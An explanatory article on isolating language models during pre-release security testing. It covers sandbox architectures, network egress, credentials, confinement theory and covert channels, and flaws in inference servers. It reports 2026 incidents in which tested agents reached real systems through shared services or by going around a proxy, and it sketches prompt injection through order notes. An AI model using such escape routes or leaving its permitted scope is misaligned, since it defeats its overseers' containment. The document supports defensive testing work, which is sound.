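# Sandboxing language models during security testing before release

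## What is tested, and what the sandbox separates

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what the software inside it can reach and change. Before a language model is released, its developers and outside testers use sandboxes for attack simulation, in which people, scripts or other models try to exploit the system with its owner's permission.

An online appliance retailer, for example, might be about to release a support assistant that answers customers in a chat window, looks up their orders, issues refunds and passes hard cases to staff. The company first builds a closed copy of every system the assistant touches and fills it with invented customers. A small team then spends a week attacking it to find out whether a stranger can get a customer's address or a refund for an item nobody bought.

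### One request, from the gateway to the refund

A tester writes in the chat window that order 4471 arrived broken and asks for a refund. The message goes to the model-serving API, which programs use to send requests to a model and receive its outputs. The API gateway receives the request first, checks that the sender has a valid key, limits how many requests each sender can make, and forwards the request.

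The inference server is the software behind the gateway that loads and runs the model. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), runs them through the model on graphics processors, and returns the output token by token, usually for many conversations at once. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In this system, it takes in text and can affect things only through the text it produces.

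The model's input includes the tester's complaint, the company's standing instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools, which are functions that the model can call by writing their name and details in an agreed format. Here the model outputs a call to the order-lookup tool with the number 4471. Another program has to read that line and run the lookup. Australia's cyber security agency, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), calls this program a harness, the layer around a model that handles planning, tool use and the checking of outputs. The harness feeds the result back to the model as new input. The model then outputs a second call, this time for a refund, and the harness runs that too. An agent is a model that runs in such a loop with tools, so that it can act over many steps.

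The refund tool then contacts the payment system, which is a downstream system, meaning any program, service or person that receives a model's output and acts on it. The mail server that sends the confirmation and the employee who reads the ticket are also downstream systems. In service, the refund tool's instruction would move money, but in the closed copy it goes to a fake payment service that replies as the real one would without paying anyone.

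Attackers can target each of these parts. They can send malformed requests to the gateway or the inference server, as they would with any web software, or look for a tool with more permissions than it needs. They can also use prompt injection, an attack specific to language models in which text placed in a model's input makes it follow the attacker's instructions. This text can come from outside the chat window. For example, a customer could write it into the delivery note of an order, and the lookup tool would later pass it to the model. The company's testers can adapt some of their attacks from ones that worked elsewhere. According to Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026), which presents two open-source tools for testing agents, an injection that succeeds against one product will often succeed against a customer service agent after small changes.

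### Two arrangements that share a name

People use the word "sandbox" for two set-ups that contain different parts of the system. A *whole-stack sandbox* contains the entire model-serving system, which testers attack. A *tool sandbox* contains only the model's tools and the code it executes, while the model itself runs outside.

| | Whole-stack sandbox | Tool sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gateway, inference server and model | Inside, as targets | Outside, often on the provider's machines |
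| Commands and code the model writes | Run inside | Run inside |
| Other systems | Stand-ins for downstream systems | Practice targets |
| Usual attacker | People, scripts or another model | The model under test |
| Permitted connection | The testers' own way in | The model's API |

The appliance company runs its week of testing in a whole-stack sandbox, where testers can crash the inference server or wreck the order database without affecting anyone outside it. The testing is meant to find the product's weaknesses before customers or criminals do. Part of such testing is now automated. Microsoft's *Configure AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry* describes a tool that generates attacks, including prompt injection and data leakage, and runs them against agents in non-production or controlled environments, where the attacks do not affect end users.

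To put the whole stack inside the sandbox, a company needs the model's weights. The model's developer has them, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weights model. *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (2026) describes a clinical pilot that ran DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters, on a single server with eight graphics processors, using the inference server vLLM. The software ran in containers, which are groups of processes that are separated from others on a machine but share its operating-system kernel. Automated tests checked that the containers could not reach public addresses, and that they shut down if a forbidden route out became possible. This system was built for radiologists, but a company could build a test environment the same way.

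A company that rents its model from a provider cannot isolate the whole system, because its closed copy needs an opening to the provider's API. The test therefore excludes the provider's inference server. The testers can still attack the prompts, the tools and the permissions, but they learn nothing about the serving software, which is left to the provider to test.

Tool sandboxes have a different purpose, which is to measure what a model can do. In security testing, that mostly means how well it can hack, so the model is now the attacker. *Best Practices for Evaluations and Evaluation Suites*, from Irregular, a company that runs such tests for AI developers, describes two kinds of practice target. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must attack vulnerable code running on a server. A network evaluation simulates a larger target, closer to the systems of a whole organisation.

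The model stays outside the sandbox partly for practical reasons, since a leading model needs a lot of specialised hardware and its developer has good reason not to hand out the weights. It also stays outside because the immediate danger comes from the agent's commands. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes Inspect, a widely used testing framework. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* treats the agent's commands as untrusted because they come directly from the system under evaluation, so Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the commands in. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a similar separation. In its *Sandbox network isolation*, a trusted process makes all the calls to the model, and the model's credentials stay out of the environment that the agent can access.

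In August 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, adopted a rule that outside testers should by default run cyber evaluations in a hardened sandbox with no internet access (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The sandbox's only outside connection is to the model's own API, the API keys are kept outside the sandbox, and testers verify the configuration before every evaluation.

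A tool sandbox covers only part of a test. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* explains that when a tester adds a sandbox in Inspect, the tools' code still runs in the main evaluation process, and only the work that it explicitly passes to the sandbox runs in the container. A tester can therefore cut the container off from every network and still leave the model with a working web-search tool. Cutting off the container does not restrict the model provider's network access either.

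It is also not always obvious who built the boundary. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares four large AI platforms, found that Anthropic supplies only descriptions of its command-line and text-editing tools, so the customer has to provide the environment where the commands run. OpenAI offers a ready-made isolated environment. Two teams can therefore both report running an agent in a sandbox when one relied on the provider's engineering and the other on its own.

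### Why testers switch the safeguards off

Deployed models usually have two kinds of safeguards. Training makes the model refuse certain requests, and separate programs called classifiers read its inputs and outputs in real time and block others. Testers often weaken or remove both.

Testers lower a model's safeguards because a refusal hides what the model can do. If a model declines to break into a practice server, it scores zero, and the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the skill. Someone who later gets around the refusal will find out before the tester does. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) argues that developers should estimate the harm a person with unrestricted access could do, because adversaries have several ways to bypass safety restrictions. It concedes that such tests only approximate the worst case, since testers can never be certain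 they have found everything a model can do. OpenAI (2026) gives the same reason for lowering safeguards in some cyber evaluations, and adds that the results do not show how its models ordinarily behave in public use.

The 2025 paper argues for testing both with and without safeguards. Testers need the first to see what customers will encounter, and the second to see what the rest of the system allows when a safeguard fails. In the support assistant's case, a classifier might catch every fraudulent refund, but with the classifier off, the stand-in payment service might pay out any sum the assistant names. The company would then know that the real payment system needs its own limit.

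One way to remove safeguards is to train a "helpful-only" version of the model that should comply with any request. *Mis-generalization of helpful-only fine-tuning*, a study of existing models of this kind, found that some still refused certain requests and that others had picked up misbehaviour well beyond what their training aimed at. Most were also sycophantic and hard to steer. A low score from such a model may still understate the risk, and its odd behaviour in a test may come from the extra training.

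Isolation matters more in these tests because they disable the refusals and classifiers that might stop a harmful action after release. Testers depend instead on the sandbox boundary and on whoever is watching the run. ASD's November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, covers tests with reduced or disabled safeguards and cautions organisations against relying solely on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards.

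The tests themselves add to the risk. Anthropic points out that cyber evaluations favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and that testers run them many thousands of times. To illustrate the effect of repetition, if a model had a one in 10,000 chance of crossing the boundary in any single run, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one crossing in 5,000 runs would be 1 − 0.9999^5000, or about 39%. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI all reported tests in which models reached real systems outside the exercise. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

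### What the boundary is for

*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) defines a sandbox as a controlled environment with explicit mechanisms for isolation, monitoring, intervention and the capture of evidence. The definition excludes any environment that lacks a meaningful boundary or a way of producing evidence. (A "regulatory sandbox" is a legal arrangement under which companies try out products with an authority's supervision, and is not meant here.) In security tests of language models, a sandbox is meant to protect real systems, protect secrets and test data, and leave a usable record.

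A model can harm real systems without being hostile. When UK AISI released its toolkit, it said its main concern at the time was accidental damage to infrastructure. The appliance company's testers might trigger hundreds of refunds in an afternoon, and the stand-in keeps them from reaching a bank. Testers also set a scope, which lists the targets, actions and network areas that the test permits. Anthropic wants every prompt to state the scope as an instruction ("You should not access the internet"), not as a claim about the environment. The boundary determines what the model is able to do, so wherever it allows more than the scope permits, the testers are relying on the model to follow instructions.

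Testers sometimes deliberately leave part of a test's scope without a barrier to enforce it. In some cyber tests, UK AISI gave agents live internet access so that they could fetch tools as a human attacker would, which made the tests more realistic.

The secrets in a test include API keys, customer records and the answers to the test itself. A model that finds the answers can get a high score that is a poor measure of its skill, so METR's documentation explains how to keep a scoring service or a hidden test set out of the agent's reach. The US standards agency NIST had a related problem in a programme on detecting hidden backdoors in AI models, because it had to run outside teams' software on data it was withholding from them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how NIST ran each team's container inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its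 own kernel, and gave the software no access to the internet or to local data networks. With no egress, meaning no network traffic out of the environment, the software could not send the test data back to its developers. The appliance company protects its customers' records in a simpler way, by leaving them out of the test, so any address the assistant leaks during the week of testing is not a real customer's.

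The transcript of a run records the prompts, the model's visible reasoning, its tool calls and the results, but it may not be enough on its own. Singh and colleagues argue that any claim based on a sandbox test needs a description of the apparatus as well as a transcript. Their example is a robot whose force measurements are complete but cannot support a claim about safe contact because the calibration file is missing. Tests of the support assistant could have the same problem. If nobody noted whether the classifier was on when a fraudulent refund went through, the transcript would show that the attack worked but not whether it had to get past the classifier.

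Software defaults can also damage the record. Inspect removes a test's containers when the task ends unless the tester turns that off. Its built-in sandboxes also keep only the final portion of any command output above 10 megabytes, without reporting an error. A tester who expects to need the full output must make the command write it to a file, then copy that file out before Inspect removes the container.

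## How the layers of isolation work

UK AISI sorts isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools the model has and whether it can execute code at all. Host isolation keeps that code from taking over the host machine, and network isolation controls which other systems the code can contact. A test can be strict on one axis and lax on another. For example, a container with no network connection still shares a kernel with other containers on the same machine, and a virtual machine with open internet access protects its host but does not protect other systems. UK AISI's engineering playbook, published in June 2026, advises matching the containment to the risk of the work. A written quiz about network protocols needs much less containment than a test in which a model without safeguards writes attack code.

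### Tooling

The list of tools sets the outermost limit on what a model can affect, because the harness returns an error for any tool not on it. If the appliance company's assistant can only look up orders and issue refunds, an attacker who completely controls the model through prompt injection can still use only those two functions. But if the list includes a command-line tool, that single entry covers everything the installed software can do, so the host and the network have to limit the model instead.

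Testers can also limit what a tool can do. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists three ways of sharing a folder with an agent: read-only, read and write, and read and write without deletion. Testers can instead require a person to approve each call. Anthropic tried this in Claude Code, its programming agent, and found that users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as they saw more of them. It then added a sandbox that let the agent work largely without asking, and this cut the requests by 84%.

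METR's *Isolation Levels*, part of the manual for its testing platform, advises testers to treat any tool that runs on the model provider's machines, such as web search, as a grant of network access. The platform can reject model requests that use these tools. It can also reject requests that supply an image or file as a web address, because the provider's servers would fetch it. The rejection message names the refused item but not the setting that would permit it, because the model under test may read the message.

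### Host

The kernel is the core of an operating system. To open a file or send data, a program makes a system call, and the kernel checks the program's permissions and carries out the request. Code that takes over the kernel controls everything running on it. The usual ways of isolating an agent's commands differ mainly in which kernel handles the commands' system calls.

| | Shared with the host | What must fail for an escape | Speed | Graphics processors |
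| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Container | The kernel | The kernel's separation of processes, or a setting that grants too many privileges | Close to an ordinary program | Available |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | The kernel, behind an intermediary | The intermediary, then the host's restrictions on it | Slower file access and connections | Limited |
| Micro virtual machine (Firecracker, Kata) | Hardware, but no kernel | The control program or one of its few simulated devices | Starts in a fraction of a second to seconds | Usually none |
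| Full virtual machine | Hardware, but no kernel | The control program or one of its many simulated devices | Slowest to start, most memory | Possible if the host gives up a whole card |

The host's kernel handles system calls from programs in a container. It gives each container a separate set of files and processes, but *Tracekit Box* (2026), a design for running agents in micro virtual machines, points out that a single flaw in that kernel exposes every container on the machine.

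Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls, so an attack written for the host's kernel runs against different code. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for AI agents in healthcare, reports that gVisor adds 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and has an overhead of 20 to 40% on sequential file reads. The agents in that system waited 500 to 3,000 milliseconds for each model response, so users would hardly notice the added delay. Some programs that run in an ordinary container do not run under gVisor, because it does not implement every system call. *Shrinking the Kernel Attack Surface Through Static and Dynamic Syscall Limitation* (2025) rates gVisor's isolation below that of full virtualisation, because gVisor still depends on the host's operating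 system.

gVisor can mislead testers, too. METR warns that some sensitive interfaces look open inside it because gVisor imitates them, although nothing done to the imitation reaches the host. Anyone scoring an escape test therefore has to check whether the agent reached the host itself.

A micro virtual machine gives the sandbox its own kernel and only a few simulated devices. An agent that takes over this kernel can't leave the machine without also exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor, the control program that separates the machine from its host. Firecracker starts in the low hundreds of milliseconds, fast enough for *Tracekit Box* to give every job its own machine. Kata Containers wraps each container in a light virtual machine, which uses more memory and slows startup.

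Extra controls can slow programs down more than the virtual machine does. On METR's platform, a loop that started one program after another started about 35 a second in a locked-down Kata virtual machine with half a processor core, compared with about 410 a second in a less restricted version of the same machine. The locked-down version doesn't let each program run until it has recorded the start. With 64 such loops running at once, the difference disappeared.

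A full virtual machine simulates a more complete computer, so it can run almost any operating system, including Windows for the machines in a practice office network. The larger set of simulated devices also gives an attacker more code to probe. UK AISI supplies a plugin for full virtual machines for its high-risk evaluations. Anthropic first ran Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, entirely inside a full virtual machine, and any failure during startup made the product unusable. Anthropic later moved the agent's control loop outside and kept code execution inside. Customers' security software also could not monitor what happened inside the virtual machine.

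None of the stronger runtimes on METR's platform can give a sandbox access to a graphics processor, so a task that needs one runs in an ordinary container. METR suggests compensating for the weaker isolation by blocking internet access, monitoring more closely, requiring human approvals or using a dedicated machine. The problem is worse for a whole-stack sandbox because its inference server needs graphics processors.

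Developers strengthened this layer after the incidents of summer 2026. Anthropic moved its high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. OpenAI, which had given each run its own container, now requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.

### Network

Under deny-by-default egress, a sandbox cannot contact anything outside until someone adds an exception. By default, a sandbox on METR's platform can reach the other containers in its own test and an internal service that looks up names.

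Most agents need some exceptions. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a tool for confining agents' code on Linux, notes that agents have legitimate reasons to contact model APIs, documentation servers and public package registries, from which programmers download software. Testers put such destinations on an allowlist and block the rest. A program called a proxy often enforces the list by receiving outgoing requests and forwarding only the permitted ones.

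An allowlist of hostnames doesn't reliably stop an agent from sending data out, because a website that supplies data usually accepts it too. METR's proxy therefore also limits what the sandbox can do at each allowed host. By default, it allows requests that fetch something and blocks those that carry more than one byte of content, so an agent can copy a project from GitHub but not publish one there. METR acknowledges that the web address and headers of a permitted request can still carry information out.

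An allowlist entry permits everything its destination can do, which Anthropic learned from a flaw that outsiders reported in Claude Cowork. The product's allowlist had to include Anthropic's own API, which accepts file uploads, so a user's files could end up in a stranger's account even though every rule worked as written. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant". It fixed the flaw with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own session token.

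The most common exception to network isolation is access to a package mirror, an internal server that holds copies of public software packages so that the sandbox can install them without contacting the public registries. OpenAI's test environment used one to reduce direct outside access and make installation more reliable. When an agent requests a package that the mirror doesn't have, the mirror usually fetches it from the internet, so the mirror needs an outside connection even though the sandbox has none.

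### Credentials

METR's platform keeps keys out of the agent's sandbox so that the agent cannot reveal them. The agent sends its request without a key, and a proxy checks the request against the rules, then adds the key and sends the request on. METR also restricts each key to named paths on the outside service, because a page that repeats a request's details in its reply would show the agent the key.

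The agent can still misuse the service through the proxy. If the appliance company's assistant can ask for any refund, the bank will pay it whether the assistant or the proxy holds the payment key.

Short-lived tokens limit the damage when a credential leaks. A token is a temporary key, often valid for one session and a few actions. Anthropic keeps users' credentials on the host and gives Cowork's virtual machine a session token, which Anthropic can cancel without affecting the user's login. An agent that makes several calls a minute can still do a lot before a one-hour token expires, so the token's permissions matter as much as its expiry.

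Giving each run its own token also makes it easier to tell which run did what. That is hard when runs share a credential, as many of OpenAI's research workloads did for the package mirror. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in July 2026.

Canary data detects leaks but doesn't prevent them. A canary is a fake key or unique string that nobody has a reason to use, so if it appears elsewhere, it has leaked. The appliance company could give one invented customer an email address that occurs nowhere else and search outgoing traffic for it. Anthropic added a canary string to an internal discussion of a working attack prompt after an employee pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read those messages.

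### The theory of confinement

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the problem of keeping a program from leaking information. A customer gives private data to another person's program and wants to be sure that the program cannot pass the data to that person. In a security test, the tester is the customer and the agent is the untrusted program.

The simplest rule is total isolation, under which the program calls no other program. Lampson called this quite impractical, since even reading a file involves the operating system. He replaced it with a rule of transitivity, which requires any program that a confined program calls to be confined too, unless the customer trusts it. Under this rule, a tester who does not trust the package mirror has to confine it along with the agent.

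Lampson also sorted possible leaks by channel. A program can write to storage that an outsider later reads. It can hide information in a legitimate channel, such as the amount it bills for its work. Or it can use a covert channel, which nobody meant to carry information. For example, a program might compute hard for one second and rest for the next, while another program on the same machine times its own work and reads the pattern as ones and zeros. Lampson noted that suitable coding makes such a channel reliable even if the effect is very faint, as long as it isn't zero. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity.

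The operating system could hide the signal by forcing the program's activity into a pattern that the customer chooses. Because this can use a lot of resources, Lampson offered the less demanding alternative of limiting how much information a channel can carry. A slow leak poses almost no risk to model weights, but it is still a serious risk to keys and test answers. At one bit per second, a one-terabyte file of weights would take about 250,000 years to leak, while a 256-bit key would take a little over four minutes.

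Confinement also needs something to enforce it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and small enough for people to analyse and test completely. CSF Tools' *AC-25*, a reprint of an entry in NIST's current catalogue of security controls, gives the same requirements.

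Real sandboxes can fall short of Anderson's requirements for a security monitor. The monitor must be small enough to verify. Anderson judged a commercial operating system of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions too large, and the Linux kernel, on which containers depend, now has tens of millions of lines. The monitor must also always be invoked, and a proxy fails this requirement if it is not the only way out. In one of UK AISI's tests, a proxy was meant to hide the institute's identity from an agent, but the agent reached outside services without going through it.

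Some recent designs apply the reference monitor directly to agents. *Kairos* (2026) treats the model, its tools, its memory and every process it starts as one unit, and places the monitor at the edge of that unit. The monitor does not need to determine whether a tool call or a script caused an action. No action becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it. The design assumes that the host is trustworthy and that the model's provider is not working with the attacker.

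*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that the host is trustworthy. It puts the agent and its monitor in separate virtual machines and uses processor features to protect each machine's memory from the other and from the host. An agent that takes over its own machine's kernel still cannot change the rules or the logs. In the prototype, network throughput fell by 51 to 70%, while file access and short messages slowed by less than 15%. The paper acknowledges that some timing and covert channels remain.

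### When an environment is sealed

Lampson's transitivity rule has a convenient form as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows. Each point is a system, and an arrow from X to Y means that X can open a connection to Y. A small test environment might have four points:

- **S**, the sandbox where the agent's commands run
- **T**, the practice target
- **M**, the package mirror
- **W**, the public internet

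The arrows are S→T, S→M and M→W. There is no direct arrow from S to W, so a tester who tries to open a website from inside the sandbox will see the attempt fail and may conclude that the environment is sealed, even though a path runs from S to W through M.

To check properly, a tester first marks S, which the agent controls, and then each system that an arrow from S reaches. The tester follows the arrows out of a newly marked system only if an agent could make that system relay traffic, meaning pass on requests of the agent's choosing. The tester repeats this until there is nothing new to mark. The environment is sealed only if W remains unmarked.

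In this example, the arrows from S lead to T and M, and T has no outgoing arrows. If M can only deliver packages, the procedure stops with S, T and M marked and W unmarked. If a flaw in M allows an agent to send other requests through it, the procedure continues along M→W and the environment is open. The cables and firewall rules are the same in both cases, so the result depends only on whether M has such a flaw, which the tester may not know. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's tests reached the internet through a service of this kind.

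A cautious tester would therefore assume that any service can relay traffic, and would remove the mirror's connection to the internet (M→W). Staff could choose the packages in advance and load them into the mirror before disconnecting it for the test. Even if the agent then took full control of the mirror, it could not reach the internet through it. However, the agent also could not install any package that the staff had failed to anticipate.

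The practice target (T) needs the same care because the agent is meant to break into it, so it always counts as a system that can relay traffic. If someone connects T to the internet to download updates, every successful attack on T also gives the agent a route to the internet. Four systems have twelve possible connections between them, counting each direction separately, and a check made only from inside the sandbox (S) covers the three that start at S.

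OpenAI's redesign follows this logic. Its technical report on the incident concludes that blocking direct internet access was not enough when workloads could reach shared services, cloud systems or private network links that offered "transitive paths" out. OpenAI now bars high-risk workloads from both direct and transitive internet access, apart from a cached service for specific tasks. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these workloads can still reach. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised service from changing its own network boundary, which would add a new arrow to the graph.

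### Two layers and one common cause

OpenAI also put two layers of network isolation around high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one at the surrounding cluster of machines. The second layer adds less protection if it tends to fail at the same times as the first.

If two layers each fail in one run out of 100, the chance that both fail in the same run is 1/100 multiplied by the chance that the second fails *given that the first has failed*. If the layers are independent, that second chance is still 1/100, and both fail in one run out of 10,000. But if whatever breaks the first layer always breaks the second, both fail in one run out of 100, and the second layer adds no protection.

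Real systems lie in between. For example, one program might write the settings for both layers and, in one run out of 200, make a mistake that opens both. If other faults, independent of each other, bring each layer's total failure rate up to the same one in 100, both layers fail together in about one run in 199. A tester who measured each layer separately would still find a 1% failure rate for each and might multiply the two figures, which would understate the risk of both failing by a factor of about 50. Over 5,000 runs, the independent layers would fail together 0.5 times on average, and the linked ones about 25 times.

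Layers that share a kernel, password or administrator can also fail together. Anthropic says that Claude Cowork's virtual machine has six main isolation mechanisms, but only two operate outside the machine's own kernel. An agent that took over that kernel could defeat the other four at once. Anthropic keeps those four minimal and relies on the outer two.

The agent itself can also make a failure in one layer more likely to be followed by a failure in the next. The 1/100 figures are for failures that happen by chance, but an agent that has just broken through one layer is likely to be skilled, persistent and still looking for a way forward. If such an agent broke through the second layer one time in four, both layers would fail in one run out of 400.

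Anthropic concluded from the incidents of July 2026 that it had largely been relying on a single layer, the configuration of the test environment. It now wants several layers, including monitoring that can intervene during a run.

### Checks before a run

Anthropic requires outside testers and itself to verify the configuration before every evaluation. A single blocked request is not enough to do this. Aident's *How to Test AI Agent Sandbox Network Isolation*, a software vendor's guide, recommends trying both a website's name and a fixed numerical address, because a filter can block a web request while the name lookup still sends information out. It also recommends contacting an approved address, if the rules permit one. If that request also fails, the others may have failed only because the test script is broken.

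These probes cover the connections that start at the sandbox. To check the others, someone has to read the configuration of every service within reach. METR's platform does not yet test itself for escapes before a run, so METR tells its users to read the final network rules and confirm that they permit only the intended destinations. The platform does refuse to start a strict run if a required control is unavailable. This is safer than substituting a weaker sandbox without warning, which a tester might notice only after the run.

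Anthropic then wants the model under test to attack its own sandbox. The model first looks for weaknesses in the configuration and then tries to get out, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test runs without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. Because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, Anthropic advises probing the sandbox at length beforehand. Frontier models can also examine the surrounding infrastructure. In July 2026, UK AISI published a case study of using them to look for misconfigurations in its own research platform.

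A failed escape attempt is weak evidence that a sandbox is secure. If 300 independent attempts all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1%, because at 1% the chance of 300 straight failures is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 straight failures, and a rate of one in 1,000 would still mean an average of five escapes in 5,000 runs. The calculation also assumes that later runs resemble the attempts. Anderson went further in 1972, writing that when a "tiger team" attacks a computer system to test it and fails to get in, all anyone can say is that the system's security is unknown. Supervised probing is good for finding flaws to fix, but a failure to find any should not persuade a tester to remove another layer of isolation.

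Testers also need to confirm that each task is solvable. If a practice target is offline, an agent may look for another way to complete the exercise, which Anthropic says makes the agent more likely to leave the permitted scope. Tighter isolation can also make a task unsolvable. Disconnecting the package mirror, for example, may cut off access to a program that the intended solution needs, so someone should solve each task in the finished sandbox, not in an earlier, more open version.

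Finally, stating the scope in the prompt as instructions guards against mistakes in the set-up. An instruction not to use the internet still applies if somebody misconfigures the network, whereas the claim "You do not have internet access" becomes false. Anthropic thinks that a false claim of this kind may have led its models to question whether the systems they encountered were real.

### Threats that isolation stops, reduces or leaves untouched

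A sandbox that passes all these checks still protects only against some threats. The design by Abdollahi and colleagues is among the strictest described here, but they exclude incorrect outputs and the misuse of authorised services from its guarantees. In the table, "stops" applies only if the boundary itself holds.

| Threat | Effect of isolation | Reason or condition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accidental damage to files on the host | Stops | The agent's commands see only the sandbox's files |
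| Direct connection to the internet | Stops | Deny-by-default egress, with no exceptions |
| Theft of a key | Stops | The key stays outside and never appears in a reply |
| Attack on the host's kernel | Reduces | A separate kernel means that a further layer must fail |
| Escape through a shared service | Reduces | Each connection removed closes a route |
| Data sent to an approved destination | Reduces | Limits on requests help, but a permitted request can carry data |
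| Covert channels | Reduces | Separate machines share less, and limits slow the leak |
| Prompt injection | Leaves untouched | The model still reads the text, though isolation limits what it can do next |
| Misuse of a permitted tool | Leaves untouched | A fraudulent refund uses the same route as a valid one |
| Tools run by the model's provider | Leaves untouched | They run on machines outside the tester's control |
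| Flaws in an inference server outside the sandbox | Leaves untouched | The boundary surrounds only the agent's commands |
| Harmful output that a person or program later acts on | Leaves untouched | The output leaves the sandbox by design |

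## Flaws found in model-serving software

Outsiders have found many flaws in the gateways and inference servers that testers attack in a whole-stack sandbox. Most of the public evidence about these flaws comes from advisories. An advisory describes a flaw, lists the affected versions and usually names the version that fixes it. Most of the flaws also have a number in CVE, a public catalogue, and a severity score out of 10.

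Nearly all the flaws found in model-serving software are of kinds that long predate language models. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 GitHub advisories that mentioned language-model components and found no new type of coding weakness. Code injection was the most common weakness, with 24 cases. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 251 flaws from 18 projects for building and running AI systems. The patterns that recurred most across projects were exhaustion of a server's resources (16 flaws), bypassed access controls (13), forged requests (11) and unsafe loading of model files (9).

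### Code execution on the server

The most serious flaws let an attacker run code on the inference server. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), an advisory from 2 February, describes one in vLLM, the inference server that the radiology pilot used. If the model accepted video, an attacker could take over the server by sending it a malicious video. Averlon's *CVE-2026-22778* gives the flaw a score of 9.8 and lists the affected versions as those from 0.8.3 until the fix in 0.14.1. vLLM requires no key by default, and GitLab warns that the attack was feasible even on servers that required one. A key might not protect the appliance company either, because if its assistant accepted customers' videos of broken machines, the harness would forward them to the server with its own valid key.

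An attacker used a flaw of this type in November 2026 against NEAR AI, a company that sells access to open-weights models. NEAR AI (2026) reported that the attacker ran code on one of its servers through a flaw in SGLang, another open-source inference server. The attacker could watch requests as the server processed them, including those in a confidential mode that runs the model in a trusted execution environment. Such an environment uses processor features to shield data from the machine's operator, but NEAR AI acknowledged that it does not protect against flaws in the software running inside it. From the compromised server, the attacker reached other systems and took the account details of about 100 users, along with chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents.

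A whole-stack sandbox with no route to the company's other systems would have stopped the attacker at the first server, but everything in that server's memory would still have been exposed, including the requests, the standing instructions, any keys and the model's weights. Although the appliance company's customers are invented, such exposure could seriously harm a developer testing an unreleased model. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, has described a flaw in SGLang that let remote attackers copy all of a model's weights if the server had no API keys set.

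Blocking outbound connections does not fully protect these secrets, because the server still has to answer requests. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) ran a honeypot, a decoy that imitates real services to record attacks on them. They captured code that would have searched a server for cloud and AI provider keys and returned them in the reply to the attacker's request. In a sandbox, keys could leave the same way through the testers' connection, so the testers have to keep everyone else off it.

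Different inference servers can also have the same flaw. In 2025, the security company Oligo reported a pattern it called ShadowMQ, in which servers accepted network messages without checking who sent them and loaded them in a way that could run code. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs Exposing Meta, Nvidia, and Microsoft Inference Frameworks* (2025) traces the flaw to a Meta framework, which Meta fixed in October 2024. By then, other projects had similar code, and some had copied it directly from one another. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in version 0.18.2 of its TensorRT-LLM server, where it had a severity score of 8.8, and vLLM made a newer engine without the flaw its default. SGLang's fixes were incomplete, and Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve remained unpatched.

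The pattern reappeared in 2026, when CERT/CC described a new case in a backup feature of SGLang and two more in other optional features. The affected connections carry messages between parts of the serving system, so customers don't need to reach them. A sandbox that exposes only the gateway blocks outsiders from these connections, but not an agent whose commands run on the same internal network. Because inference servers share code, adding a second brand as a backup may not give a tester an independent layer of protection.

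A test copy of Triton, another inference server from NVIDIA, quickly goes out of date. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Product Security Update Advisory* lists two flaws from 2025 that exposed the server's memory, both fixed in version 25.07. The security company Wiz had shown that an attacker could combine one of them with other flaws to take over the server. In May 2026, CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24207* (2026) recorded a way around Triton's authentication, with a severity score of 9.8, and NVIDIA told users in its *Security Bulletin* (2026) to install version 26.03 or later. By September, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-900)* (2026) listed versions up to 26.06 as vulnerable. A sandbox built in May and not updated would have had known vulnerabilities by the autumn, and testers would have learned little from it about a production server that had since been updated.

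If the inference server runs in a container, the tools that connect the container to the graphics processors become part of the sandbox boundary. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit is one such tool, and in July 2025 Wiz disclosed a flaw in it that let a malicious container take over its host. The flaw had a severity score of 9.0 and affected versions up to 1.17.7. NVIDIA fixed it in 1.17.8. Someone who broke into an inference server on a host with an affected version would have had a way out of the sandbox, even if every network rule was correct.

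### Requests forged from inside the network

Some flaws let an attacker make the server send requests of the attacker's choosing. This helps the attacker because other systems often trust requests from inside the network. Servers for models that read images are prone to this kind of flaw because many will fetch an image from any web address a user supplies.

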